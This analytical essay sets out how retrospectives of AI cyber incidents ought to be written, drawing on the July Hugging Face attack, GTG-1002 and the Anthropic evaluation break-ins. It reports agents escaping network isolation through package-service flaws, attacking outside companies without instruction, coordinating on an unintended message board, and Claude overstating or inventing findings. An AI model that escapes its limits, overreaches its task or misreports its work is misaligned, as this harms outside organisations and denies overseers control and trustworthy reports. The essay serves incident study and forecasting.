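> About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research prototype similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The prototype had special training in persistence and teamwork. The agents had a command line and a package service but no intended internet access. Classifiers, product instructions and auto-review were off. Network isolation was on but failed. Runs often used many millions of tokens, and many lasted for days. The prototype's lead over the best public model is unknown.

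The full entry lists each field on its own line. A company that will not publish the exact budget can still give the order of magnitude, or say how many times larger it was than the largest budget a customer can buy.

| Field | Full entry | What readers learned about the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and checkpoint of every model, with its share of the runs | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed prototype, with shares of the attackers |
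| Availability | Who can use it, what it does inside the company, any planned release | Prototype used by a few staff and not meant for release |
| Dates | End of training and date of the incident | Incident dates, and that the prototype was in training while the first message board existed |
| Special training | Which skills or habits, and roughly how much training | Persistence and collaboration, "among other capabilities" |
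| Lead over the best public model | Scores of both on a relevant test, and the gap in months | Similar size to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scaffold | Name, version, memory management, helper agents | A research set-up, unlike the one in products |
| Tools and network | Every tool, every reachable service, internet access | Command line and package service, with no intended internet access |
| Instructions | Full text of the standing instructions and the task | A summary of the main rules |
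| Safeguards | Each one listed as on, off or failed | Classifiers, product instructions and auto-review off, isolation failed |
| Budget | Limits and actual use per run, in tokens, hours and money, and how many runs hit a limit | Often many millions of tokens and several days, with exact budgets withheld |

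## Record what humans did and what the system did alone

Two incidents can involve the same model, scaffold and budget but provide very different evidence about capability, because a person may have done the hard part in one of them. A retrospective therefore has to describe the agent's autonomy, meaning how much of the work and decision-making, and which kinds, happened without a human doing or approving it. Anthropic summarized autonomy as a single percentage in November 2025, and the dispute that followed shows what such a figure leaves out.

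### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. It called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them, and VentureBeat reported that the number was four.

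The hackers had built a scaffold that ran many copies of Claude, and they deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. A person entered a target, and Claude then looked for weaknesses in the target's systems. People gave approval before the break-in, before Claude used stolen credentials to get further, and before it took the final selection of data.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" on its own and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter post of the same title adds that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If each target counts as a campaign, 30 complete attacks would have needed 120 to 180 such decisions, but the real number was probably lower because most of the attacks failed.

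Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check everything it claimed to have achieved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, was more cautious in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people built the scaffold, which was the hardest part, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

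### What the critics found missing

Many security researchers doubted the report because they could not check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. A specialist known as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, also expected the names of the hackers' tools and the kind of information they took. Dan Tentler, who cofounded a security company, says in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* that he wants to see logs. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details but got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

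Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. This partly answers the defenders' complaint. The indicators matter less to a forecaster because, although they would help confirm that the attack happened, the traces of a break-in may look much the same whether a person or Claude typed the commands.

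Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked questions closer to a forecaster's. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but pointed out that readers still did not know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had made things up or how reliable its work was. They also did not know which tasks Claude had sped up and which the hackers could have done with ordinary tools.

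Anthropic has since published more, though mostly for defenders. Its September publication, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators of compromise for newer cases. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely welcomed it. For GTG-1002, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the human role only as input "at a few key moments".

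### A percentage of what?

Anthropic has described the 80 to 90% figure in at least four ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", and in the shorter post it is a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the hackers had automated 80 to 90% of the work that "previously required humans" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). His written statement applied the figure to the campaign's tasks.

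The share of a campaign, the share of its tactical work and the share of work that previously required humans are different quantities. Choosing a target is part of a campaign but is not tactical work. Building a scaffold for Claude is part of the campaign too, but earlier hackers did not need one, so it isn't work that previously required humans. Tentler seems to have taken the figure as a measure of how often Claude complied, since he asked why Claude would "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time".

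Other details in Anthropic's accounts lead to different percentages. In one of the full report's two example sequences, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the working time was at least 86% in each, and probably about 95%. Graham also estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human. Measured by number of people, Claude's share would be 10 of 11, or 91%.

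A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an attack on one target takes 1,000 actions, and people take 20 of them. They choose the target, approve the break-in, select the data to steal and check Claude's results 17 times. Each of Claude's actions takes 30 seconds and each human action takes 6 minutes. People also spent 200 hours building the scaffold, which they used on 30 targets.

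| What the writer counts | AI | Humans | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| Working time during the attack | 8 h 10 min | 2 h | 80% |
| Working time, with one thirtieth of the time spent on the scaffold | 8 h 10 min | 8 h 40 min | 49% |
| Choice of target, approval of the break-in and choice of data | 0 | 3 | 0% |

All four rows describe the same attack. The figure in the first row is easy to inflate by accident. If the logging software split each of Claude's actions into ten entries, Claude's share would rise to 99.8% without any change in the attack.

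A percentage also doesn't show when people stepped in. If the 20 human actions are spread evenly, Claude takes at most about 50 actions before someone checks its work. If they all come at the start, it takes 980 in a row. Suppose every action has a 1% chance of a mistake that only a person can repair. Claude would get through 49 actions without such a mistake about 61% of the time, but 980 only about once in 19,000 attempts. The AI's share is 98% in both attacks, but the second would be evidence of a far more reliable agent.

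Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The shorter post first gave the speed as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) No person can type that fast, so the speed is good evidence that people did not write each request. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions. We can also infer little from it about how capable each copy of Claude was, because 30 copies that each make one request every ten seconds together make three per second.

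The human share is even harder for Anthropic to estimate, because the company could see what the hackers did with Claude but not necessarily what they did elsewhere. If someone spent a day testing stolen credentials by hand, or discussing with colleagues which company to attack next, Claude's logs might not show it.

### What to record instead

A writer can replace the percentage with a few facts, which the table lists for GTG-1002 and for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

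| Field | GTG-1002 | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The hackers | OpenAI set the test tasks, but the agents decided to attack |
| Who chose the target? | The hackers | The agents |
| What did people prepare? | The scaffold and a false explanation of the work | The test, the prototype's special training and the reduced safeguards |
| When did people intervene, and why? | Perhaps 4 to 6 times per campaign, mainly to approve the next stage; times not given | Nobody directed the attack, but staff had paused and restarted the tests days earlier |
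| Longest stretch without a human | Not given; the example sequences lasted 1 to 6 hours | Not given for a single agent; the group worked for days |
| How many instances? | Not given; many accounts, each with separate instances | About 700 |
| Did they work together? | Yes, through the hackers' scaffold | Yes, through a message board that OpenAI had not intended |

A writer who counted only actions might give the two attacks similar percentages, but the attacks are evidence of different abilities. GTG-1002 showed that Claude could do much of the work of hacking when people chose the targets and checked its results. In the July attack, the agents also chose the target and organised themselves.

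The most informative field is the list of interventions. Each entry should give the time, what the person did and why. An approval, a correction, a piece of information and a task done by hand are very different kinds of help. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* relays examples from the Wall Street Journal of what the hackers told Claude, such as "yes, continue" and "are you sure?" "Yes, continue" may have contributed only permission, but "are you sure?" may have rescued the operation if it led Claude to discover that the credentials it had just reported did not work.

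The log should also include refusals. If a person turned down 5 of an agent's 20 proposals, their judgment shaped the result. An agent whose 20 proposals were all accepted within seconds could probably have managed without the approvals. In Anthropic's examples, people took between 2 and 20 minutes to review the findings and approve the next step, which is long enough for real checking, but Anthropic does not report how often they refused.

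The writer should report how many hours the agent's longest stretch without a human lasted and what it achieved in that time, since an agent can spend a night repeating the same failed command. According to CyberScoop, the GTG-1002 hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham testified that they also took lunch breaks. Anthropic used these habits as evidence that the hackers were in China. The habits also suggest that Claude rarely worked for long without somebody nearby, because an agent that needed no one could have continued overnight. This is only a hint, since the hackers may have had other reasons to keep office hours, but a log would have shown how long Claude worked alone.

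Counting the instances prevents readers from crediting one agent with the work of many. In GTG-1002's case, it is also unclear whether Claude or the hackers' software planned the work. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as dividing complex attacks into smaller tasks for other copies of itself. In another, it describes the software as tracking the attack and controlling when it moves to the next stage. If Claude did the planning, the campaign is evidence that it could manage a project lasting several days. If the software did, each copy of Claude may only have had to complete a series of short jobs, which is a much less impressive skill.

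The scaffold seems to have mattered a great deal. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it received the highest possible risk score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to its scaffold, which linked the techniques into one continuous operation. They also note that MITRE ATT&CK has no code for this, so a description limited to its codes would have left out what made the attack unusual.

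People built that scaffold, so part of what made the campaign remarkable was a human achievement. However, such help may not stay scarce. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 anyone could download software that reproduced much of the scaffold. A forecaster needs to know exactly what people contributed to an incident, not just the 80 to 90% figure, to check later whether that contribution still requires a skilled person.

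The September report describes human involvement more usefully than the 2025 one. In most of its hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Members of one Russian-linked group intervened mainly to improve their agents' instructions. But the report says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in a data theft lasting about 34 hours, and that phrase raises the same question as the percentage.

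### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have rated automation in levels for decades. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for machines that people operate remotely under the sea, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role:

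- At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator, and both of them plan and carry out tasks.
- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- At level 4, the user is an approver, who only resolves problems the agent can't and signs off on important actions.
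- At level 5, the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but not guide it.

GTG-1002 fits level 4 best, because people mainly approved important steps. But they also reviewed Claude's findings and decided what it should do next, which is closer to level 3. Between approvals, Claude worked as if at level 5. Like a percentage, a single level hides this variation, but it at least describes a relationship readers can picture.

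Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it ask before every action, and a weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple job. A low autonomy level in an incident report is therefore not evidence of low capability. The hackers may have kept the approval steps because Claude needed them, or because they didn't want it to alert a government agency by accident.

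Feng and colleagues suggest finding out how much help an agent needs by testing it first with no human involvement, then adding a little in each round until it succeeds. An incident is like a single round of this test. If the agent succeeded, the help it received was enough, but it might have succeeded with less.

The scale has two other limitations for incident reports. It defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, so it has no level for an agent that takes up a project nobody requested, as the July agents did. Under this definition, the user can also be another AI. In July, one agent managed others through the message board, and a report that counted this as user involvement would make the group look less independent of people than it was.

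Writers who use a scale must also name it, because the same term can have opposite meanings on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. Morris and colleagues (2023) named their levels after the AI's role, so their "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. Feng's "consultant" is the user, who gives advice while the AI is in charge of the work. Level 3 is an equal partnership between human and AI on Morris's scale, but on Feng's the agent takes the lead.

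*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) offers a better basis for an incident report. Its five levels are built from four kinds of authority: carrying out tasks, dividing them into smaller ones, starting them, and changing how humans and AI work together. A writer can report each kind separately and ignore the overall level. In GTG-1002, Claude carried out most tasks, people started them and controlled how the work was shared, and it is unclear who divided the tasks. During the July attack, the agents did all four.

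### The dispute over "rogue" and "autonomous"

Wording, like numbers, can distort an account of an incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how companies and many investigators have described the July attack. They argue that calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" draws attention to the machine's behaviour and away from the people who set its goals and limits. They attribute the attack to ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible.

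Their strongest evidence is a list of what OpenAI's staff knew and did over 64 days, from the first warning on May 26 to July 29, when the company found a last copy of the model still running. Before the attack, staff noticed trouble three times. Each time they either let the tests continue or restarted them. None of this is apparent from a sentence such as "rogue agents broke into Hugging Face". (The list places the message board's 1,200 users under June 27, although the outside investigators counted them on the board that agents set up in July. Numbers in a log need the right dates too.)

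Forecasters, like lawyers, need to know about these decisions because they determined how much opportunity the agents had. Another company using the same model might have had no incident if it had stopped its tests at the first warning. An intervention log should therefore include the occasions when people saw a problem and chose not to act.

A retrospective that leaves out what the agents did alone is as incomplete as one that leaves out what the staff did. The agents found the way into Hugging Face without anyone showing it to them. If OpenAI's staff had made exactly the same decisions with a much weaker model, Hugging Face would have been safe. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model's outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". That may be the right starting point for deciding who is liable, but it doesn't help predict what agents will be able to do.

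The disputed words are also too vague to settle the matter. "Autonomous" can mean that nobody approved each step or that nobody chose the goal. Much of GTG-1002's campaign was autonomous in the first sense, but humans chose the goal. "Rogue" can mean that an agent disobeyed its instructions, escaped its owner's control, or merely did something its owner regrets. Cotra's "rogue deployment" is easier to defend because she defined it, so readers can check whether a case qualifies.

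A neutral entry avoids the problem by stating who did what. For the July attack, it could read:

OpenAI staff set the agents' tasks and turned off several safeguards. The agents' attack on Hugging Face broke their instructions, and nobody told them to attack or approved any step. On May 26, staff saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but did not stop the tests. On June 27, after an alert, staff advised that the tests could continue. On July 5, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. Staff made partial repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together between July 10 and July 13. OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 20 and shut down the research models on July 23.

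## Grade how new and how hard the work was

A neutral entry like the one above records who did what during the July attack, but not how impressive the work was. Early readers seemed to disagree about how impressive it was. Willison called the attack "very sophisticated", while SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. Both can be right, because familiar techniques can still be hard to use against a real company.

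A retrospective should assess separately whether the method was new to the world, whether a skilled person would have found the work hard, and whether the target was well defended. Climbing Everest by the usual route, for example, is very hard but no longer new. A burglar who enters a bank through an unlocked door has shown little skill.

Novelty helps forecasters judge whether the agent could have copied the method from its training data or the web. Difficulty, measured in hours of skilled human work, lets them compare the incident with a model's time horizon. Details of the target's defences help them judge whether the same agent would succeed elsewhere.

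### A scale for novelty

An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. A writer can grade each step of an attack by how much of its exploit already existed.

| Grade | What the agent used | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public exploit, as found | The published version works on a copy of the target without changes |
| 2 | A public exploit, adapted | The published version fails on the copy, but the agent's version works |
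| 3 | A known kind of flaw in a new place | The software's maker did not know about the flaw, but public catalogues describe its type |
| 4 | A new kind of flaw | No catalogue entry fits, and outside specialists can find no earlier example |

The grade depends on when the agent took the step. If someone publishes an exploit on Monday and an agent uses it on Tuesday, the step is grade 1. If the agent had found the same flaw by itself on Sunday, the step would have been grade 3 or 4.

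The term "zero-day" often makes a step sound more original than it was, because a flaw that is new to the software's maker may still be a kind of mistake programmers have made for decades. JFrog, which makes the package service in the July incident, calls the flaws zero-days in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). This label rules out grades 1 and 2, but the writer still has to look up the type of each flaw to choose between 3 and 4.

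Grade 4 should be rare. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) conclude that many flaws people find in AI systems are "not fundamentally novel" and belong to classes long known in older software. Nobody can prove that a flaw has no precedent, so a writer who claims grade 4 should state who looked for precedents and where.

High grades will become less surprising over time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system that extracts patterns from past flaws and searches other programs for similar ones. Agents then judge the candidates, and engineers check the strongest by hand. This process routinely produces grade 3 discoveries. As such tools spread, forecasters should expect more grade 3 steps and update less on each one.

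### One incident, several grades

The agents' work in July covers at least three grades.

| What the agents did | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in with publicly exposed credentials | 1 | Anyone who found the credentials could have used them |
| Took control of a machine inside OpenAI on July 19 | 2 | The flaw and an exploit for it were public, but the agents customized the exploit |
| Broke through the package service, several times | 3 | The maker did not know about the flaws, which seem to be of familiar types |

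Credentials fit grade 1, even though they are not exploits, because the agents used something public without changing it. Nothing in OpenAI's technical report clearly reaches grade 4.

The writer should grade every important step and explain which ones the attack depended on. "AI agents discover unknown flaws" and "AI agents use leaked passwords" would both be accurate headlines about this incident, but they would change a forecast by very different amounts. OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, and it got out only by exploiting the package service, so the escape depended on grade 3 work. The attack on Hugging Face began with the use of credentials, which is grade 1 work, but the agents then needed flaws in the company's own systems to get further.

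The number of flaws found can differ from the number the agents used. Willison noticed that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight, but OpenAI may have found some of those after the incident, when it used its models to look for more.

Grading each step separately can also miss originality in how the steps fit together. In one part of the attack, the agents passed information through a series of ordinary public web tools, which OpenAI describes as a creative combination. Each tool on its own was grade 1. A writer should add a sentence about the combination, because planning it may have been harder than any single step.

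A method can also be new to the world but not to the agent that uses it. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced a technique that another agent had already worked out. If the second agent learned the technique from the message board, the step was grade 1 for that agent, even if it was grade 3 for the first agent. A forecaster who saw only "grade 3" and "GPT-5.6 Sol" would credit the model with a discovery it may not have made.

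### How many hours would a skilled person need?

An estimate in human hours needs a definition of the human. Barnes, who founded METR, once defined the difficulty of some programming tasks as the time needed by "a decent engineer who doesn't have context on this particular codebase". She meant somebody who knows the language and the general technology but didn't write the program and doesn't specialize in the part with the bug. The program's author might find the bug in ten minutes, while a newcomer might spend two days learning how the program works. The estimate should also assume that the engineer starts with everything the agent had, including any passwords or hints.

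The quickest way to get an estimate is to ask a panel of experts. Each should answer separately, and the writer should publish every answer. If five experts say 10, 20, 40, 80 and 400 hours, the average is 110 hours, which is higher than four of the five estimates. The geometric mean, which METR uses for its human times, is 48 hours. The range may be more useful than either, because it shows that the experts disagree by a factor of 40.

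Hindsight is probably the largest source of error. Experts who have read the solution know which approach worked, and may forget to count the days they would have spent trying others. How the writer words the question also matters. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey about model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and to how finely the survey's questions distinguished between answers. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

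A better but more expensive method is to time a skilled person on a copy of the target. This replaces a guess with a measurement, but one person's time can depend on luck. Someone who notices the crucial clue early may finish in a tenth of the time an equally skilled colleague needs. The copy may also lack the real system's traffic, clutter and defenders. If the person gives up after 40 hours, the writer should report "more than 40 hours" instead of dropping the attempt, because leaving out failures makes the work look easier than it was.

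Barnes had in mind engineers paid $100 to $200 an hour, so a 100-hour attempt would cost $10,000 to $20,000 per person. The company also has to find people who have not read about the incident, which gets harder once it publishes a retrospective.

The third method is to compare the work with benchmark tasks that already have difficulty ratings. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for example, describes 71 cybersecurity tasks that range from novice to expert. Nine models each attempted every task ten times. If a step in an incident closely resembles some of the expert tasks, a forecaster can also look up how often models complete them.

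Most of the error here comes from the word "resembles". Benchmark tasks often tell the agent where to look, as ExploitGym's do, so a comparison with them would leave out the hours needed to find the flaws that the agents discovered in July. Ratings can also go out of date. Barnes wanted METR's tasks to stay equally difficult even if somebody posted a solution online, but real flaws may become easier to exploit once a solution is public.

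A company could reasonably publish the panel's range in its first report and time people on the hardest step later. Readers need an estimate for that step as well as for the whole job, because twenty two-hour steps can differ greatly in difficulty from one 40-hour problem. An agent that completes each two-hour step 95% of the time, with no retries, will complete all twenty about 36% of the time, but it might have almost no chance of solving the single 40-hour problem. In July, different agents could also do different steps, so the total would be an even weaker measure of what one agent could do.

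### Why an agent's running time is not human time

An agent's running time is much easier to find than human hours because the logs contain it, but it can overstate or understate how hard the work was.

Agents often work faster than people. *Patch the Planet* describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber, with limited guidance, set up a lab for finding software flaws in less than a day. Trail of Bits, the security company that worked with it, estimated that the job would ordinarily take at least several weeks by hand. If "several" means three 40-hour weeks, that is 120 hours. A forecaster who took the day as the difficulty would underestimate it by a factor of at least five. (The estimate of several weeks is itself an expert judgment by a participant in the project, with no upper limit.)

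Adding up many agents' time can produce the opposite error. If all 700 or so of July's attackers had worked throughout the roughly 13 hours it took to gain control of several clusters, they would have spent about 9,100 agent-hours, or more than four years of full-time human work. But many were probably doing the same things. Wijk and colleagues quote the agent that coordinated much of the earlier work as reporting "too many duplicate efforts". A small team of people who talked to one another might have needed far fewer hours.

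Running time also depends on how fast the company's computers are and how many copies of the agent it pays for. Doubling either can shorten the running time without making the task easier. A retrospective should report running time as part of the budget and estimate human hours separately.

### How METR ranks incidents by difficulty

METR takes account of human difficulty without timing anyone. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, drawn from METR's own tests, company documents and two anonymous reports. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

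Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier. It ranks overreach by how difficult a person would have found the agent's work, and deception by how difficult it would be to catch consistently.

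The catalogue therefore allows comparisons between incidents that have little else in common. But because it ranks work by tier first, extremely difficult work in a low tier still scores below easy work in a higher tier. Forecasters should compare difficulty only within a tier. The ranking also doesn't include hours, so forecasters can't use it to show that one case was twice as hard as another.

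METR acknowledges that many public accounts contain very little information, which makes cases harder to grade. Retrospectives that include novelty grades and estimated hours would help. METR could then check the model's rankings against the experts' hours and see whether the model tends to overrate certain kinds of work.

### How well defended was the target?

A company's size or fame is a poor measure of its defences. Hugging Face has invested in security, but its business includes running models and code from strangers. Martin Alderson, in a commentary that Willison quotes, points out that this gives attackers many more opportunities than they would have elsewhere. The July attack is therefore weaker evidence about companies that never run outsiders' code, such as many banks.

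A useful entry describes what an outsider could reach, whether fixes already existed for the flaws, who was watching, and how far one stolen password would get an attacker. It should also include the defences that held. After the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the other agent's technique, it tried to get from one Hugging Face machine to information about the wider system, and the system blocked the attempt. If the entry left this out, a reader might think that running code on one machine gave the agent access to everything.

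The strongest evidence of good defences is that skilled people have tried to find a weakness and failed. Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026) reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world. Every earlier audit that covered the faulty code had in effect failed at the same task. Finding a bug of the same age in a program that nobody had examined would be much less impressive. A writer should therefore say how closely people had checked the relevant part, since even a famous program can have neglected parts.

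### The Binance theft: what did the AI contribute?

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Many people suspected AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found the theft's scale and sophistication alarming and warned that AI would soon make such attacks worse. In a column published the same day, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, but he thought it likely because the thieves had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

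Binance released its first account of the theft on November 3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the thieves used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, describes a multi-stage attack that also relied on an employee's compromised computer. The operation began in June, more than four months before the money disappeared.

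Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, assessed the hack very differently from Zhao. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was hijacking Binance's AI tool, which helped the thieves reach two more engineers' computers on October 20. He said none of the other steps, which included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, required a model.

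Segal's argument about what the theft required is persuasive, but it doesn't establish whether the thieves used AI. They could have had an AI model write the recruiter's messages or study Binance's software, even if people could have done the same work. So Zhao may be right that AI makes hacking easier, but the steps Binance described are weak evidence for it.

To judge the AI's contribution, a writer should ask what would have happened if the same people had spent the same time with ordinary tools. They might have succeeded anyway, succeeded later or at greater cost, or failed. Suppose the thieves had a 30% chance of success with ordinary tools and 33% with AI. Their success would then be only 1.1 times as likely with AI as without it, so the theft would be weak evidence that AI helped them, whether they stole $6.3 billion or $6,000.

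The same question applies to the hijacked tool. If an ordinary administrative program with the same permissions would have worked just as well, the tool gave the thieves access but no skill. If it found a route to the engineers' computers that the thieves had missed, it also added skill. A retrospective could settle this by describing, in general terms, what the thieves asked the tool to do and which decisions it made.

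The methods used in a theft are stronger evidence of AI use than the amount stolen. The Miami Herald reported on two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 that together cost almost $600 million. Nick Carlsen, who investigates North Korean thefts for the company TRM Labs, thought it highly likely that the hackers had used AI because their methods were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Lee, by contrast, was reasoning from the importance of the victim. Carlsen's inference could still be wrong, since groups of hackers also improve by learning and recruiting. But the April thefts may be better evidence about AI than the Binance theft, which was more than ten times as large.

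### Hard work that did no harm

Readers who judge an incident by its damage can also overlook impressive work. Beginning on July 9, an agent at OpenAI used another zero-day in the package service to replace a trusted piece of software with its own version. The agent was trying to get a machine in its test to run the replacement, which would have let it complete its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any system had run the replacement.

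The agent exploited a flaw that JFrog had not known about, so this work is probably grade 3 on the novelty scale. It would rank near the bottom by harm, because it contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face and, as far as anyone knows, did no other damage. But it is better evidence of technical skill than the use of leaked credentials, which did far more to get the agents into Hugging Face.

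The absence of harm is still informative, but about what happened after the agent completed the technical step. Harm then depended on another machine loading the false software. If no machine happened to request it, the agent was unlucky. If a check rejected it, the defence worked, and the agent would have needed more skill to succeed. Writers should state which of these happened when they know, because "no harm" covers both.

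## Count the attempts, the failures and the missed cases

To estimate how often an agent would succeed, a forecaster needs to know about the other runs, including those in which nothing happened, even if the retrospective grades the agent's work precisely. Anthropic published several counts of such runs in the summer of 2026, after it searched its own records for cases like OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's four incidents

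Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each evaluation, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the evaluations. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with a single instance of Claude working actively for about 10 to 34 hours.

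In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

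### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. It began on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents by the next day. It managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything, so without the search all three incidents might still be unknown.

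The first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in the missed set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

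### Which denominator?

The denominator is the number of comparable attempts or opportunities from which the reported events came. Anthropic's figures allow at least three denominators, but the one a forecaster would most want is missing.

| Denominator | Size | Runs that broke into real systems | Rate | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the widest scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million | How many such runs should Anthropic expect if it repeats the same mix of work? |
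| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | How much must a reviewer read to find one? |
| Cybersecurity runs in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | How often does an evaluation of this kind end in a real break-in? |
| Runs that really had internet access | Not given with the scans | 7 | Unknown | How often does Claude break into real systems when it has the chance? |

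The rate in the third row is about 2,900 times the rate in the first. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only "1 in 69 million" would probably think Claude was much safer than a reader who saw only "1 in 23,500" would.

The largest denominator is the easiest to inflate. If Anthropic had scanned another 481 million transcripts in which Claude corrected spelling, the first rate would have halved without any change in Claude's behavior. Transcripts also vary in length, so a helper agent's log of a few minutes counts as much as the log of a 34-hour attack.

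Only the last row is suitable for forecasting what agents will do when they can reach the internet. Many of the 141,006 runs may have had no connection, and those runs provide no evidence about whether Claude would have attacked anyone. If 70 runs had access, Claude broke into real systems in 10% of them, but if 7,000 did, the rate was 0.1%.

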